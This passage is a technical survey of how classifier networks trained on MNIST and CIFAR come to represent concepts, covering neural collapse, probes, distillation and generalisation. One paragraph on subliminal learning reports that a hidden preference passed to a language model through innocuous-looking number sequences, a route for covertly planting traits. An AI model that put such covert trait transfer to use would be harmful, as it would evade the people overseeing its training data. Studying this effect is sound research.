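As the output weights grow, they also change direction, which can change the classifier's answers in a way that multiplying them all by ten would not. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry and colleagues, 2017) derives the direction they approach. Its basic case is a linear classifier with two classes, trained by gradient descent on data that some linear rule separates perfectly. The length of the weight vector w grows without limit, but its direction w/‖w‖ converges to that of the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that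 keeps the nearest training examples as far away as possible. This happens even though the loss has no explicit term for the margin or the length of w.

This happens because, under cross-entropy loss, an example's pull on the weights shrinks roughly as exp(−s) once it is well on the right side of the boundary, where s is its score in favour of the correct class. If two examples are at distances 1 and 2 from the boundary, the nearer one pulls about 2.3 times as hard as the farther one when the weight vector w has length 1, and about 22,000 times as hard when w has length 10. As the weights grow, the nearest examples therefore determine the direction of w almost entirely, and each step turns the boundary away from them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the result as a case of implicit regularisation, in which training selects one of the infinitely many separators with no training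 errors.

The result holds from any starting point, provided the steps are small enough. It is specific to gradient descent, and Soudry and colleagues point out that Adam, the method the TensorFlow tutorial uses, leads to a different bias. Convergence is also so slow that nobody trains a digit classifier long enough to reach the maximum-margin direction this way. According to *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018), the remaining gap shrinks as 1/log t after t steps, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

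Soudry and colleagues also proved a version for cross-entropy with several classes, which would apply to the digit network's output layer if the hidden layer stayed fixed. Once the network classifies every training image correctly, the activations are separable, as the theorem requires. The more basic gap is that the hidden layer also keeps changing, so training can enlarge the margins by moving the activations as well as by changing the direction of the output weights.

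### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured how activations change during training. They trained three standard types of image network on seven datasets, including MNIST, and continued long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training data. The last-layer representations repeatedly settled into the same rigid arrangement, which the paper calls neural collapse.

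Its main features concern the spread of the activations within each class and the positions of the class averages. For the spread, let Σ_W be the average covariance of the activations around their own class mean, and Σ_B the covariance of the class means around the overall mean. With C classes, the measure is

(1/C) Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†),

where † marks a generalised inverse and Tr adds up the diagonal. It is a ratio of noise to signal, within-class spread over between-class spread, taken across all the directions in which the class means differ. It fell towards zero during training, meaning that the network gave almost identical activations to all the training images of a digit.

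The other measure uses the centred class means, which are the class means after subtracting the overall mean. In neural collapse they become equally long, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches −1/(C − 1) for C classes. For ten digits that is −1/9, an angle of about 96 degrees. With equal numbers of images per digit, the ten centred means add up to zero. If each has length 1 and every pair has cosine c, the squared length of their sum is 10 + 90c, which must be zero, so c = −1/9. This is also the greatest possible separation, because if ten vectors of equal length had an average pairwise cosine below −1/9, the squared length of their sum would be negative, which is impossible.

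Each digit's output weights also line up with its centred class mean, and the network comes to choose the digit whose class mean is nearest to the activations. The gradient helps explain the alignment. Every step adds activations from images of a digit to that digit's output weights and subtracts activations from images of other digits, so once each digit has a single activation pattern, the weights are built almost entirely from these patterns.

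Collapse continued after the networks stopped making errors on the training data, and test accuracy usually rose over the same period. On MNIST it rose from 99.32% to 99.71% for one type of network and from 99.65% to 99.70% for another. The median gain across all datasets was about a third of a percentage point, but on ImageNet, the hardest dataset, two of the three networks got worse. These gains are weak evidence that collapse improves generalisation. The training schedule also cut the learning rate tenfold at two points, which could have raised accuracy by itself.

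Later work suggests the link is even weaker. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that activations for test images do not collapse in the same way as those for training images, and that in several settings more collapse on the training set goes with worse test performance. Others have found that collapse does carry over to test images, so this is disputed.

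Full collapse would also discard information about how similar the classes are, even though that information helps reduce the expected loss. If every pair of class means is equally far apart, the representation no longer shows that 4s resemble 9s more than they resemble 0s. This doesn't contradict the earlier proof about true probabilities, because that proof concerns the expected loss and collapse comes from driving down the training loss.

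### Deriving collapse without any images

To explain why so many different networks end in the same arrangement, theorists use a drastically simplified model called the unconstrained feature model or the layer-peeled model. It removes everything before the last layer and treats the activations of each training image as numbers that the optimiser can set freely to lower the loss. A typical version also penalises the size of the activations and the output weights, which is similar in effect to weight decay.

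The collapse within classes then takes only a few lines to prove. Fix the output weights at their best values. Each image now has its own small problem, which is to find the activations h that minimise

cross-entropy(W₂h + b₂, y) + λ‖h‖².

Cross-entropy is convex in the logits, the logits are linear in h, and the penalty is strictly convex, so there is exactly one best h. Two images with the same label y have the same optimization problem, so they get the same h. Even spacing is harder to prove, but the idea is that the penalty limits how long the class means can be, and by the cosine argument there is a limit to how far apart they can be on average. Shrinking one gap between logits raises the loss more than widening another by the same amount lowers it, so the loss is lowest when all the gaps are equal.

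Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) object in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* that the model's loss does not depend on the input data, so its solution depends only on the labels. If the training images have random labels, the model predicts the same ten evenly spaced points, but each now stands for an arbitrary mixture of digits. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhu and colleagues with randomly labelled images that supports this prediction. Even the lookup program from the start, which is useless on new images, could match the model's solution perfectly if it assigned each stored image the point for its label.

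Neural collapse is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned a concept of a digit. It shows what minimising the loss does to the activations of training images when the network is flexible enough to put them anywhere. The model leaves out a restriction on real networks, which have to compute activations from pixels using weights shared by all images. This restriction has visible effects during training. Yang and colleagues found that groupings present in the images themselves appear in the last layer earlier than groupings that come only from the labels, and that traces of the image-based groupings remain even within collapsed classes.

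### Stretching the space between digits

Collapse describes where training images end up, but it does not cover images that lie between two digits, such as a 4 whose top is almost closed. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal studied how training changes the representation of such images. A network's activations change continuously as the image does. If ordinary 4s land close to one point and ordinary 9s close to another, then the activations must cross the distance between those points at some stage as a 4 gradually changes into a 9.

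Their theory predicts where. Let x be a position along such a path, and P(x) the true probability that the image at x is a 9 and not a 4. How quickly the category changes at x is measured by

F_cat(x) = P′(x)² / [P(x)(1 − P(x))],

which they call the categorical Fisher information. A second quantity, the neural Fisher information, measures how sharply the last hidden layer's activity changes with x, relative to the noise in that activity. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal show that lowering the expected cross-entropy brings the two into line, so that the representation becomes most sensitive where the category changes fastest. If the log-odds of a 9 rise steadily along the path, F_cat is about 25 times as large at the boundary, where P is 0.5, as at a point where P is 0.99. The network should therefore stretch the region around the boundary and compress the regions on either side.

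To test this on MNIST, they trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units and a little noise in the last one. They made a sequence of 31 images leading from a test-set 4 to a test-set 9, using an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct digits. They interpolated between the two digits' compressed codes because blending the pixels directly would have superimposed one digit on the other. After training, the networks were most sensitive near the point where their answer switched from 4 to 9. They found the same on a sequence from 1 to 7, and again with four hidden layers. Many individual units responded smoothly along the path, and their responses tended to change fastest near the switch.

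People show a similar effect, which psychologists call categorical perception. They can more easily tell apart two stimuli on opposite sides of a category boundary than two equally different stimuli on the same side.

The derivation requires weak noise and a wide layer, and it uses the true distribution of images, whereas real training has only a finite sample. The MNIST results suggest that the conclusion also holds outside those conditions, at least on the paths tested. The theory also shows that sensitivity can peak to one side of the boundary. For two bell-shaped categories in one dimension, the peak shifts towards the category that varies more. If 9s varied more than 4s, for example, sensitivity would peak at images that are already somewhat more likely to be 9s. The shift is usually small, but it can be large when one category varies far more than the other.

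## Looking inside: evidence that the network learned more than it was graded on

The loss puts few constraints on the hidden layer, so the only way to find out what a trained network represents is to examine it. Researchers look at single units, train a linear probe on the activations, cluster the activations without labels, or change part of the network and see whether its answers change. On networks trained to classify digits, these methods don't all give the same impression.

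### What the weights look like

The quickest check is to draw the weights. Each of the 128 hidden units in the small digit network has 784 incoming weights, one per pixel, so each unit's weights can be drawn as a 28 by 28 picture. Most of the pictures show smudges of positive and negative weight with a lot of speckle, and few people could guess from them that the network reads digits. The pictures usually don't show the parts a person might use to describe a digit, such as the loop and stem of a 9.

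Gradient descent makes this less surprising. Each step adds or subtracts faint copies of training images, so a unit's incoming weights end up as their random starting values plus thousands of overlapping digits. Pixels in the corners are blank in every training image, so their weights keep their starting values unless weight decay shrinks them.

The loss also gives no advantage to a unit that responds to something a person could name. Several units that each respond to a mix of strokes can together indicate whether the image contains a loop, if the output weights combine them correctly. Rumelhart and colleagues' family-tree network did develop units that responded to features a person could name, but its training data were perfectly regular.

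The untidy weights are evidence against the idea that the network finds strokes and assembles them into digits, but the layer as a whole could still represent digit identity. The weights also cast some doubt on the claim that the network copes with ordinary changes, because a smudge of ink in a corner would reach the hidden units through weights that training never adjusted.

### Linear probes and what to compare them with

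A linear probe is a linear classifier that an experimenter trains on the activations of a network whose weights stay fixed. If the probe then identifies the digit in new images, the activations must carry digit identity in a form that weighted sums can recover. The network's output layer already classifies digits this way from the last hidden layer, so a separate probe is more useful at earlier layers, or for a property that the labels didn't cover.

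A probe's high score means little without a baseline. One baseline is the linear classifier on raw pixels, which gets 88% accuracy on MNIST. An untrained network is a much harder baseline to beat. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) describes a test on an MNIST network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, with probes before and after each operation. When the weights were random, the probes' test error fell from 8% to 2% through the layers. Each random unit computes an arbitrary nonlinear feature of the image, and a linear classifier can do more with many such features than with the pixels alone. After training, the error fell from almost every layer to the next.

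So for a convolutional network of that kind, a probe's 98% accuracy is not evidence that training put anything into the representation. Because the weights were random, the result also shows that a representation can be readable without tidy weights. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) makes a similar point about work on language: a probe can decode a lot of information from random features, so results on learned features need to be compared with results on random ones.

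A probe may also learn the task itself, rather than read out what the network has learned. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), by Hewitt and Liang, tests for this with a control task, in which each word gets a random label that it keeps wherever it occurs. A probe can do well on the control task only by memorising the labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. In one comparison, probes on a layer of the language model ELMo and on a random representation identified parts of speech with similar accuracy, but the probe on the ELMo layer was much more selective.

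Memorising is less of a problem with digits because the probe is tested on new images. A probe that memorised random labels for all 60,000 training images would still be right on only about one test image in ten. Raw pixels and an untrained copy of the same network are therefore more informative controls than random labels.

A failed probe is also hard to interpret. It shows only that a linear rule could not recover the property at that point in the network, as *Excess Separability* (2026) notes in summarising the consensus. The property may still be present in a nonlinear form or at another layer.

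A probe can succeed even if the network doesn't use the information the probe reads. The small digit network computes ten logits as weighted sums of 128 activations, so the activations can change in at least 118 independent directions without affecting any logit. A probe might read the slant of the handwriting from those directions, but the network's answers would not depend on it. To find out whether the network uses what a probe reads, an experimenter has to change the activations and see whether the logits change.

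Interventions can also mislead. If an experimenter deletes the one direction that a probe uses to read a property and the network's answers stay the same, the network may still be using the property, because other directions may carry it too. *Refit the Probe* (2026) is subtitled "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". A sensible precaution is to train a new probe after the deletion and check whether it can still read the property.

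### Ten classes from five labels

A network trained on ten digit labels is expected to represent ten digits, so a more telling experiment removes a distinction from the labels and then looks for it in the representation. Yang and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, by merging the classes in pairs: airplane with dog, automobile with frog, bird with horse, cat with ship, and deer with truck. They paired the classes by their arbitrary numbering, so there was no reason for the two classes in a pair to look alike.

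They trained ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on these five coarse labels until it made no training errors. Telling airplanes from dogs did not lower the loss. At a coarse scale, the last-layer representations showed ordinary neural collapse, with five tight, evenly spaced clusters.

To look more closely, Yang and colleagues measured the average squared distance between the representations of every two original classes,

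D(i, j) = average of ‖h − h′‖², with h from class i and h′ from class j.

Although airplanes and dogs shared a label, airplanes stayed closer to each other than to dogs, even long after the network had stopped making training errors. If only the labels mattered, all of these distances would be about equally small. A two-dimensional map of each cluster, made with t-SNE, a method that places points on a plane so that close neighbours stay close, showed two well-separated subclusters, one for each original class.

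Such maps can make clusters look cleaner than they are, so a test of accuracy is more convincing evidence. Yang and colleagues used an automatic clustering method to split each of the five groups on the map in two, without using the original labels. They then trained a linear probe to predict these ten clusters from the full representations. The probe classified over 93% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly by their original ten classes, about as well as the same kind of network does when it trains on all ten labels.

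Yang and colleagues specified two clusters per group, then tried every way of matching the unlabeled clusters to classes and reported the best result. This gave the procedure little advantage, because clusters unrelated to the original classes would score only slightly above 50% even with the best matching.

Early in training, the representations formed ten clusters that matched the original classes. These later drew together into five, but the subclusters were still there after 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training set. Longer training might eventually erase them, but nobody would normally train a network like this for that long.

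Yang and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, randomly splitting each of the ten classes in two to make 20 labels. A cat image might be labelled "cat A" or "cat B", with nothing in the image to distinguish them. Early in training, the representations moved towards ten clusters, not 20. As with the overly coarse labels, the network first grouped the photographs roughly as a person would. By the end of training, this effect had faded, but the two halves of each original class were still closer to each other than to the other classes.

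Leftover visual differences can't be the whole explanation for the coarse-label result. Airplanes and dogs look different, so a network needs different features to recognise them, and perhaps the last layer fails to remove every trace of the difference. But when VGG, an older convolutional design, was trained on the same photographs and five labels, its representations of paired classes merged almost from the start. DenseNet, another common design, behaved like ResNet. Yang and colleagues could not say why VGG was different. Some settings of the learning rate and weight decay also produced clearer subclusters than others.

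How well a network separates merged classes also depends on how different they are. CIFAR-100 is a similar collection with 100 classes, grouped into 20 natural superclasses such as aquatic mammals. When ResNet-18 trained on those 20 labels, it mixed bicycles with motorcycles but kept them apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. It also mixed crabs with lobsters. When the superclasses were random collections of classes, it separated their members much better. In a test on artificial data, small networks with a single hidden layer kept merged clusters apart only if the clusters were different enough at the start. A digit network whose labels merged 0 with 1 would therefore probably separate that pair more clearly than a network whose labels merged 4 with 9 would separate those two.

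These results support the weakest of the three claims about concepts, that a property is readable from the representation. They are interesting because the loss didn't require the network to learn this property. But the network gives the same answer for an airplane and a dog, so the experiment doesn't show that its output depends on the difference between them. By the stricter definition, the distinction is readable but isn't an internal concept.

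### Sorting digits with two labels

Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2020), in *Subclass Distillation*, ran a version of the experiment on digits. Their MNIST-2x5 task has only two labels, one for the digits 0 to 4 and one for the digits 5 to 9. A convolutional network learned the task with ten outputs, five for each label. The probability of a label was the sum of the probabilities on its five outputs:

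P(0 to 4) = p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅.

Cross-entropy depends only on this sum, so how the network divides the probability among the five outputs doesn't affect the loss. The network got 0.73% of test images wrong on the two-way task. Müller and colleagues report that its ten outputs also recovered the original digits with high accuracy, but they give no figure for MNIST.

This is weak evidence that a network finds digits on its own, because the training included an auxiliary loss that encouraged it to find groups. That loss is lower when different images in a batch have dissimilar logits, so the network spreads the images over all its outputs. The loss doesn't specify which images belong together, so the groups still had to come from the images and the network.

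A similar experiment used photographs, with the ten CIFAR-10 classes merged into two groups of five. With the auxiliary loss, the outputs matched the original classes on 64.6% of test images, compared with 39.3% without it. Guessing among the five classes in the correct group would give 20%.

The lower figure probably understates what the network represented. Without the auxiliary loss, many of the ten outputs went unused, and the images were spread across the outputs about as widely as if the network had used only four equally. With ten equally common classes, a network that uses four outputs can't label more than 40% of images correctly, however well its hidden layers separate the classes. Yang and colleagues examined the hidden representation instead of the outputs, needed no auxiliary loss, and found a much clearer separation. They also merged only two classes at a time instead of five,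 so the two experiments aren't directly comparable.

On the photographs, however, a network trained on all ten labels was better even at the two-way task, with 95.6% accuracy against 94.3% for a network trained only on the two coarse labels. This gap suggests that the coarse labels did not lead the second network to learn everything the first one did.

The ten outputs were mainly meant for distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network. In their last experiment on MNIST, Müller and colleagues trained the student to match how the teacher divided probability among the first five outputs and, separately, among the other five for each image. These targets did not show which group of five was more likely, so the student never received the answer to the two-way task. Yet when tested on that task, it misclassified only 2.06% of images, compared with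 1.57% for a student of the same design trained on the labels.

### A student that never saw a 3

That experiment follows a better-known one by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015). In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, they trained a large teacher network, with two hidden layers of 1,200 units each, on all 60,000 MNIST training images. The teacher made 67 errors on the 10,000 test images. A smaller network with two layers of 800 units made 146 errors when it learned from the labels alone, but only 74 when it also learned to match the teacher's probabilities.

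The teacher's probabilities contain more information than the labels do. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a 2 to which the teacher assigns a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, while for a differently written 2 it may be the other way round. Such tiny numbers hardly affect cross-entropy, so Hinton and colleagues divide all the logits by a number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

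q_k = exp(z_k / T) / (exp(z₀ / T) + … + exp(z₉ / T)).

At a temperature of 20, the ratio between any two probabilities becomes the twentieth root of what it was at T = 1. In the example, the probability of a 3 rises from a millionth of the probability of a 2 to about half of it, and the probability of a 7 rises to about a third of it. The student trains at the same temperature and returns to T = 1 afterwards. When T is large compared with the logits, this training is close to matching the student's logits to the teacher's, so the student learns a score for every digit from every image.

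Hinton and colleagues then removed all the 3s from the student's training images. The student made 206 test errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 test images of a 3, so it recognised about 87% of the 3s without having seen one in training. Most of the errors occurred because the bias on the logit for 3 was much too low. After the researchers raised it by 3.5, the student made 109 errors, only 14 of them on 3s, which means it classified 98.6% of the 3s correctly.

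They chose the value 3.5 because it gave the best overall result on the test set, which slightly inflates the final score. An informal reproduction, cybertronai's *MNIST distillation with omitted digit “3”*, avoids this by raising the bias until the average predicted probability of a 3 on training images matches the known share of 3s, about 10%. In its single run, the student got 91.9% of the test 3s right before the correction and 97.8% after, while the teacher got 97.4%. Changing one number can't teach a network the shape of a 3, so the student must have already learned to rank 3s above other digits.

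A harsher version of the original experiment trained the student on only 7s and 8s. The student got 47.3% of the test images, which covered all ten digits, wrong. After the researchers lowered its biases for 7 and 8 by 7.6, the error fell to 13.2%, about the same as that of the linear classifier trained on every digit.

The experiment shows that the teacher had learned a graded notion of resemblance to a 3 that applied even to images of other digits, though no label had described it. The teacher's outputs indicated how much each 2, 5 or 8 resembled a 3, and the student learned from those outputs. A lookup program that stored the training labels would have had no such information to pass on. The experiment does not show that a network can invent the concept of a 3 with no exposure to one, because the teacher had trained on about 6,000 labelled 3s.

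The experiment also gives limited support to the stronger claim about concepts. The student trained on a set without 3s and did well on a test set that included them, once the bias was right. But the 3s came from the same dataset as the other digits, and the experiment did not test noisy or shifted images, or deliberate attacks.

### Learning digits from noise

More recently, Cloud and colleagues introduced an effect they called subliminal learning in 2025. As *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) recounts, they added three extra outputs to a digit classifier and trained this teacher in the usual way on the ten digit outputs. They then trained a student, without any digit images, to copy only the three extra outputs. The student got over 50% of the MNIST test images right.

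The extra outputs have no assigned meaning, and the teacher isn't trained on them. They change during training only because they are computed from the same hidden layers as the digit outputs. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the experiment 100 times with networks of two hidden layers. Each student started from the same random weights as its teacher and learned to match the teacher's three extra outputs on 60,000 images of random noise. The students averaged 55.3% accuracy on real digits, with individual runs ranging from 26% to 76%.

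The loss in this experiment depends on the hidden layers and the weights of the three extra outputs. It does not depend on the weights of the ten digit outputs, so these keep their random starting values throughout training. Everything the student learns about digits therefore comes from changes to its hidden layers.

A short calculation shows why the shared starting weights matter. Let Δ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let J be the table of derivatives of the extra outputs with respect to the weights, on some noise image. If Δ is small, the teacher's extra outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. The student's first gradient step on the squared difference, with a learning rate η, changes its weights by ηJᵀJΔ. To see whether this agrees with the teacher's change, multiply the two together:

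Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The student's step can't point away from the teacher's change, whatever the noise image looks like. If the teacher's change was a single step down the slope of the digit loss, then to a first approximation the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged. The argument fails when the student starts from different random weights than the teacher, because most of the difference between the two networks then comes from their starting weights.

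Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, develop a fuller version of this calculation and test it on a network with one hidden layer. Their results on MNIST were:

| Student | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights as the teacher | 75.16% |
| Same starting weights, all output weights frozen | 73.11% |
| Different starting weights | 9.52% |
| Same starting weights, hidden layer frozen | 8.37% |
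| No training | 8.37% |

With different starting weights, the student did no better than guessing. Freezing the output weights hardly mattered, while freezing the hidden layer eliminated the effect, which confirms that the transfer runs through the hidden layer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* adds that training only the biases leaves the student's accuracy near 10%.

Training the student on noise also worked better than training it on real digits. Li and colleagues attribute this to the variety in noise, which exercises more directions in the hidden layer than digit images do. Accuracy also rose steeply as they increased the number of extra outputs from one towards ten, then levelled off, reaching about 83% at best.

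The calculation covers only one small step, and real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora therefore compared the gradient the student was following throughout training with the one that would have improved its digit classification. The two gradients agreed in direction on 78% of the steps, but only slightly. The average cosine of the angle between them was 0.0075, so they were nearly at right angles.

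To find out whether such a slight agreement could be the cause, Kitkana and Arora intervened. Whenever the two gradients agreed, they subtracted from the student's gradient g the part that lay along the digit gradient d:

g − (g · d / ‖d‖²) d.

The student still matched the teacher's extra outputs as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10.1%. A gentler remedy failed. A penalty that kept the student's extra outputs close to their starting values early in training, then faded out, still left it with 49% accuracy.

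These small networks are of interest because language models show a similar effect. Li and colleagues trained a language model on number sequences generated by a copy of it that had a hidden preference for cats. After training, the model named the cat as its favourite animal in 91% of its answers, up from 3%.

Subliminal learning is mixed evidence that the network learned general concepts. Training on digits changes the teacher's hidden layers so thoroughly that even outputs unrelated to digits carry the effects. The student reads digits accurately without ever receiving a digit or a label, which shows that those changes are useful for the task. But this noise-trained student learns about digits only when it starts with the same weights as the teacher did, which suggests that it picks up changes to a particular set of weights more than a general idea of what a digit looks like. The student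 that never saw a 3 could not have shared its teacher's starting weights, because its hidden layers were smaller, and it learned from the teacher's judgements about real handwriting.

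## Explaining why a narrow objective can produce a general concept

Cross-entropy alone can't explain why digit networks learn something general, because a network can also drive this loss close to zero by memorising. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, using the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They trained standard networks on the true labels, then trained them again after giving every training image a random label. No rule connects a random label to its photograph, so nothing in the second training set could help the networks label new images.

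These are their results without weight decay or any other explicit safeguard against memorising:

| Network | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (convolutional) | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Inception (convolutional) | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | true | 100% | 50.51% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | random | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy. Training on the random labels required no change to the training settings and took only slightly longer. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, a network matched the random labels of about a million photographs with 95.20% accuracy.

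Memorising takes surprisingly few weights. Zhang and colleagues proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n images of d pixels. One way to build such a network is to choose a weighted sum of the pixels that gives every image a different value, then order the images by that value. Every hidden unit computes the same sum but has its own bias, so each switches on just before a different image in the order. Its output weight corrects the output for that image, and later units correct the images that follow. For the 800 training images in the Calvin University notebook, this takes 2,384 weights and 800 hidden units, so the proof doesn't settle whether 128 units would be enough.

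The two runs differed only in their labels, so the loss, the architecture and gradient descent aren't enough to explain the good test results. The data isn't enough on its own either, because the lookup program described at the start fits the true labels perfectly but is useless on new images. It is still an open question why gradient descent arrives at a general rule when the labels match the images.

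A network can also learn general patterns and memorise individual examples in the same training run. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the training labels, the networks still fitted all the labels, and test error rose gradually with the share that were random.

### A shared stroke and a thousand specks

Part of the answer is probably that digit images vary in only a few important ways. Almost any random setting of 784 pixels looks like static, while handwritten 7s differ mostly in slant, pen thickness and the shape of a few strokes. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) is a textbook built on the idea that deep networks find and exploit such low-dimensional structure in data. But this structure doesn't single out digit identity, because slant is a regular property too, and the same network could learn to sort images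 by slant if the labels recorded it. The labels determine which regular properties lower the loss, although the experiments with merged classes showed that others can remain in the representation.

A second reason is that using a shared feature requires a shorter weight vector than memorising many cases. In the earlier example, 1,000 training 7s share a stroke, and each has a speck in a different place. Suppose a linear unit has to give each image a score of 1, and all these patterns are equally strong. If the stroke contributes a to the score and each speck contributes b, then a + b = 1, and the squared length of the weight vector is a² + 1000b².

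| Solution | a | b | Squared length | Score of a new 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorise the specks | 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Use only the stroke | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shortest weights | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

A new 7 has the stroke, but its speck is somewhere new, so its score is just *a*. The shortest weights that fit the training images therefore also work on new images.

Suppose instead that half of the images, chosen at random, have a target of 1 and the other half have a target of −1. The stroke appears in both halves, so it can't help tell them apart, and the shortest weights have a = 0 and a weight of 1 or −1 on every speck. Their squared length is 1,000, and a new 7 gets a score of 0. So a preference for short weights produces a general detector when the labels are consistent and a memorised list when they are random, much as in the experiment on photographs.

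Gradient descent has such a preference on linear models, even with no penalty on the size of the weights. Zhang and colleagues note that it always converges to a solution with a small norm, meaning a short weight vector. *Theory IIIb* (2018) reports that the related result about maximum-margin solutions extends to deep networks. Its claim that this resolves the puzzle is premature, because it assumes that a large margin or a small norm is what makes a network accurate on new images.

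*Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) proves that linear models with more weights than data points can reach training and test errors near zero with arbitrarily large weights. In MNIST, for example, if a corner pixel is blank in every image, a weight of a million on that pixel makes the weight vector enormous without changing any score. Good performance therefore doesn't require small weights, but they may still be why gradient descent, starting from small random values, finds a general rule.

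### How much the architecture contributes

Architecture affects how well a network classifies new photographs. Both networks in the first table were trained with the same loss on the same images and fitted the true labels perfectly, but Inception got 85.75% of the test images right and the network with one hidden layer only 50.51%. Inception is convolutional, so it applies the same small filters all over the image and can recognize a pattern in one place after learning it in another. The network with one hidden layer has to learn the pattern separately for each place.

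The small digit network has no such advantage. Each of its hidden units connects to all 784 pixels, starting with random weights, and nothing in the design depends on which pixels are neighbours. If someone scrambled the pixels of every MNIST image in the same way, the network would learn the digits equally well, apart from luck in the starting weights, even though a person could no longer read them. So an architecture suited to images can't explain why this network classifies about 98% of new digits correctly, though it helps to explain why convolutional networks do better.

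Explicit safeguards against overfitting matter less than one might expect. Inception reached 85.75% test accuracy without weight decay or randomly cropped training images, and 89.05% with both.

### What "simple" explains

Researchers often combine these points into the claim that training favours simple functions and simple functions generalise. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) reviews several versions. Belkin proposes that training picks the smoothest function that fits the data. Wilson, and separately Mingard and colleagues, describe a preference for functions with low Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes the function.

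An older theory connects simplicity with good performance on new data, but it concerns whole families of functions. If a family is too limited to fit arbitrary labels, low training error probably means low error on new data. The random-label experiment shows that image networks are not limited in this way. The newer explanations concern the simplicity of the one function that training selects, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem that links this simplicity to accuracy on new data. They discuss some recent bounds that apply to individual networks, but those are tight only when networks that fit the data happen to be compressible, which is an assumption about the data.

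They also object that no function is simple in itself, because simplicity depends on how one describes it. For example, if the images recorded the specks 100 times as strongly, the information would be the same, but the shortest weights would then take 91% of each training score from the speck and 9% from the stroke. The shortest weights suit digits because the way the network measures length matches the way the images vary, and calling those weights "simple" doesn't explain this match.

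Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to fill the gap. One is to assume that the world is simple, which they find hard to believe in general. Another is that people make data simple by how they collect and organise it. This fits MNIST well, because its makers gave every image the same format, with one roughly centred digit and little else. A network that learns a short rule for these images succeeds partly because of how people prepared them.

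A preference for simple features can also lead a network to learn the wrong one. For example, a bright pixel that predicts the label would be simpler than any digit. A fuller explanation would need an account of which properties of an image a network recovers.

### Recovering the factors behind an image

Suppose each image depends only on a few unobserved factors, called latent variables, such as how open the top of the digit is and how long its tail is. A training problem is identifiable if every best solution recovers those variables, up to a stated kind of transformation. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) proves that ordinary classification is identifiable under a particular model of the data.

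In this model, each class c has a fixed vector v_c of length 1 in d dimensions, and all classes are equally common. An image of class c starts as a latent vector z, also of length 1, drawn with probability density proportional to exp(κ v_c · z). The larger κ is, the more tightly the latent vectors of a class cluster around v_c. A fixed continuous function g, which never turns two different latent vectors into the same image, then turns z into pixels. g can be extremely complicated, and the network receives only its output.

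Write h(z) for the network's last-layer representation of the image that comes from z, also in d dimensions, and w_c for the output weights of class c. Cross-entropy is a strictly proper scoring rule, so at the lowest expected loss the network's probabilities equal the true ones. Bayes' rule gives the true ones, and softmax gives the network's:

exp(w_c · h(z)) / Σ exp(w_k · h(z)) = exp(κ v_c · z) / Σ exp(κ v_k · z).

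Divide this equation for class a by the same equation for class b. The sums cancel, and taking logarithms leaves

(w_a − w_b) · h(z) = κ (v_a − v_b) · z.

This holds for every pair of classes and every z. Reizinger and colleagues assume that the class vectors are spread out enough for the differences v_a − v_b to cover all d dimensions, which takes at least d + 1 classes. One can then choose d pairs whose differences point in independent directions and stack the d equations as

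M h(z) = κ V z,

where the rows of M are differences between output weights and the rows of V are differences between class vectors. V is invertible because its rows are independent. M must be invertible too, because otherwise some combination of its rows would be zero, and the same combination of the rows of V would then have to give zero for every z. So

h(z) = κ M⁻¹ V z.

The representation is a linear function of the latent variables, but the network is nonlinear because it has to undo g to compute the representation.

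A case with one latent variable shows why the result is linear. Suppose the log-odds of a 9 over a 4 are 3z, and the output layer multiplies a single activation h by a weight u. Then u·h must equal 3z for every z. An activation of z³ would contain the same information about z, but no value of u makes u·z³ equal to 3z everywhere. The output layer can only take weighted sums, so the layer before it has to produce an activation proportional to z.

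### What the experiments recovered

Reizinger and colleagues first tested the theorem on artificial data with known latent variables. They trained networks to predict the class, then measured how much of the variation in the true latent variables a linear map from the representation could explain on new data. With 100 classes, the results were:

| Latent variables | Tightness κ | Variation explained |
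|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 99.8% |
| 10 | 10 | 97.2% |
| 20 | 10 | 82.1% |
| 5 | 50 | 65.5% |

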